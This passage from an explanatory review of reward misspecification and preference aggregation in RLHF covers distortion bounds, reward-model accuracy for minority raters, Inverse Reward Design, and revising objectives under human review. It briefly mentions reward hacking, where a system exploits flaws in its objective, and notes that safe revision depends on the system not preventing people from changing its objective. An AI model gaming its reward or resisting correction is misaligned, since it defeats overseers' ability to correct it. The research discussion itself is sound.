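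To predict what each kind of user would choose, developers need every kind of user to have rated every relevant kind of response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this requirement on the same helpfulness and harmlessness data, with artificial labels showing how each response would fare under the other instruction. They gave the reward models the rater's aim as an input and varied how often the type of prompt matched it. When prompt type and aim always matched in training, all three model designs scored just below 55% on new cases where they did not match, little better than guessing. The pneumonia models' data had a similar gap, since no hospital record showed what happened to asthma patients treated at home.

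Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched cases. It improved further with a design that discouraged the network from encoding the type of prompt, especially when prompts and aims were closely linked. But the researchers think better data collection matters more than a better design. Developers could assign prompts to raters at random, or ask raters to explain their choices. The experiment relied on developers knowing each rater's aim, which they often don't.

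Features of the responses can also be correlated with each other. In another test, the researchers calculated the true reward from a response's truthfulness and how well it followed instructions, without giving the models either score. On new cases where these two qualities were negatively related, the reward model's accuracy was 64.5% if they had been unrelated in training, but 57.8% if their correlation in training had been 0.9. On cases like the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would have revealed little of the problem.

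### How much average utility comparisons can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the damage from pooling by "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a training method achieves. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user prefers A to B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))). A larger β means choices follow utility more reliably.

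If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

**(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),**

even with unlimited users. This is about 5 when β is 10. To see why, suppose 4.8% of users value response A at 1 and all the other responses at 0. The remaining 95.2% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Users in the minority almost always choose A, and each majority user chooses the alternative about 52.5% of the time. Overall, A wins half its comparisons and so does every other response. The data give no reason to single out A, although its average utility is five times as high as any other's. A minority user's preference is 100 times as strong, but it moves the probability of a choice only 20 times as far from 50%.

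RLHF can do worse than this limit. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, twice the limit. The distortion can grow exponentially with β when developers require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do. In the paper's example, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response C, which the trained model can hardly ever give because the original model almost never gave it. That leaves A, which the majority likes a little, and B, which only a tiny minority wants. Both usually lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because the minority strongly prefers it. The trained model therefore gives almost everyone B, which leaves the majority worse off.

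A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. These are worst-case results for a single prompt, so they do not show how much utility real chatbots lose.

A method can also do well on average and still harm particular groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and calculated distortion for the whole population and for five overlapping groups, such as those defined by age, gender and expertise in coffee. Methods that served everyone the same mix raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning,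 compared with 1.12 from serving all four coffees equally often without any training.

Their own method learns a mix for each group and combines the mixes for people who belong to several groups. It reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a separate sample of the ratings, which probably favoured their method. The method also needs a record of every user's groups, in training and in use. If the recorded groups are unrelated to preferences, it has the same worst-case limit as a method that treats everyone alike.

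### Accuracy for raters with uncommon preferences

Several studies from 2026 measure how well reward models predict different users' choices. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared users whose preferences were common in the training data with users whose preferences were rare. The table gives each method's accuracy on two benchmarks, Personal-LLM and DSP. GPO and P-RLHF are existing methods for personalising a reward model, and reweighting gives users with rare preferences more influence in training.

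| Method | Personal-LLM, majority | Personal-LLM, minority | DSP, majority | DSP, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.9% | 56.7% | 78.8% | 31.5% |
| GPO | 88.8% | 34.0% | 78.2% | 33.7% |
| P-RLHF | 89.3% | 70.3% | 78.4% | 69.7% |
| Reweighting | 90.1% | 73.3% | 76.4% | 72.7% |
| PAFO | 91.1% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 74.5% |

On DSP, the standard model scored the minority's preferred response higher in less than a third of cases, while guessing would be right in half. Personalisation did not reliably help, because the majority still dominated training. PAFO trains a separate model for each group and then trains a single model to reproduce those models' judgements. It needs group labels only during training. It did best for the minority on both benchmarks, but simple reweighting achieved most of the gain.

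Differences between countries appear to be smaller. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested a general reward model on raters from seven countries. The model's accuracy ranged from 52% for Mexico to 64% for South Africa. Further training on each country's data raised the average from 58.6% to 62.1%, although accuracy for South Africa fell. The paper's full method, which concentrates on choices the general model gets wrong but gives less weight to the most extreme disagreements, reached 63.4%.

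Not every personalised model favours the majority. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports an accuracy of 65.3% across all cases and 65.2% when every group of similar users counts equally, despite large differences in group size. The second average could still hide a badly served group if another group did unusually well.

Information about the individual user can make a model's judgments much more accurate. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best reward models were right 70–75% of the time without a profile of the user, while a model that received the user's own criteria was right about 98% of the time. The criteria also defined the correct answers, so the comparison shows how much information was missing but not how much of it a developer could collect.

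Demographic records may supply little of the missing information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent their judgements were. Yet with small samples of raters, removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic corrections would miss errors caused by this inconsistency.

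### Adding terms or inferring them

When developers know what is missing, they can add it to the objective, much as predicting illness instead of cost improved the selection of patients for extra care. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem still applies if any other valued attribute is missing and can fall far enough. The new term also needs a weight. In the hospital example, an hour of interpreting is worth 4 units to the patients who need it but only 0.4 on average. A scheduler that used the average would still cut the 2 hours of interpreting, because the loss of 0.8 is smaller than the gain of 1. A minimum level of interpreting would protect these patients better.

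*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes a way to allow for terms the designers forgot. The system treats the stated objective as evidence about the real one. It starts with a range of possible real objectives and gives more probability to those under which the stated objective would have worked well in the setting the designers had in mind. In a new setting, it avoids actions whose value varies widely across the likely objectives.

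Suppose the designers wrote the scheduler's objective for a hospital where nobody needed an interpreter, and another hospital now wants to use the scheduler. The first hospital provides no evidence about whether an hour of interpreting is worth 0, 1 or 10 units. Cutting an hour to gain appointments worth 1 unit would change the true value by +1, 0 or −9, so a cautious system would not cut the hour. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this cautious approach reduced reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its objective.

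The method assumes that the designers chose well for the original setting, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states explicitly. If the designers overlooked some patients at the first hospital who needed interpreters, the system would treat the omission as evidence that interpreting has little value. The range of possible objectives must also include interpreting.

### Learning the spread of preferences

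Distributional preference learning has the practical advantage of needing no record of the hidden context. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include detailed information about raters. But caution about disagreement can hurt the minority it is meant to protect. In the university example, information about the Pell Grant has an average value of 8 and a standard deviation of 6, while essay tips have an average of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6. If a model fits a bell curve to each, the 1st percentile is about −6.0 for the grant information and 1.5 for essay tips. A system that chose by 1st percentile would pick essay tips, because it would treat the grant's unusually large benefit to some students as a risk.

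Giving different users different responses avoids a compromise between their preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that no way of combining people's preferences is neutral. This approach works for advice that affects only the person who asked, but a hospital with one interpreting budget, or a platform with one set of rules, still has to decide how much weight to give different people's needs.

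### Optimising less hard

In the video example, a platform that stopped at a watch time of 2 would get the best possible result. But the proxy does not show where to stop, because it keeps rising, from 0.75 to 0.94, while true utility falls from 1.50 to 0.94.

A more precise restriction is to forbid the system from changing anything the objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, with a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. This restriction is difficult to apply because the system must hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. It also preserves existing shortages. If the hospital already has too few interpreters, the restriction prevents further cuts but does not add interpreters.

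Developers of language models already limit optimisation by keeping the trained model close to the original. Gölz and colleagues' exponential result shows that this limit can make RLHF's worst case worse, because the model may be unable to give the response most people want.

### Revising the objective in use

Designers can also change the objective as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest counting whichever attributes have the highest sensitivity at the moment, and rechecking at regular intervals. In the video example, watch time starts 16 times as sensitive as well-being, so the platform counts watch time. The two become equal when both are at 2, and the platform stops there.

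In the model, regularly revising the system's objective provably keeps improving true utility if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it, doesn't prevent them from changing its objective, and doesn't waste resources. If the system might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in watch time, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. Combining regular revision with a ban on changing attributes the objective leaves out leads to the best possible outcome in the model, but requires the assumptions of both methods.

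The reviewers also have to notice the omitted attribute and know whom it affects. The hospital gains 0.5 units of appointments for each hour of interpreting it cuts, compared with an average loss of 0.4. Reviewers who looked only at averages would leave the objective unchanged, but they would see the problem if they asked the patients who need interpreters.

### Keeping some decisions with people

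Holmström and Milgrom found that an employer may do better to put easily measured tasks in one job and the others in a different job, so that rewards for the measured tasks do not draw effort away from the rest. A hospital could divide work the same way, letting the system schedule routine appointments and leaving interpreting to a manager. This is less drastic than the general presumption against predictive systems that Wang and colleagues propose.

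People overlook things too. The doctors who could have corrected the health-cost algorithm's choices did little to change them, and a manager who never hears from patients may cut interpreter services just as readily as a scheduling system would. Testing whether experts use information that a model lacks can help a hospital decide which judgements to leave to its staff.

The division also works only if the system cannot use the resources needed for the decisions it does not make. If appointments and interpreting share a budget, a scheduler that fills every available hour will leave the manager with nothing to allocate to interpreting. A separate budget for interpreting prevents this, but the hospital can then no longer move money between the two when that would help everyone.
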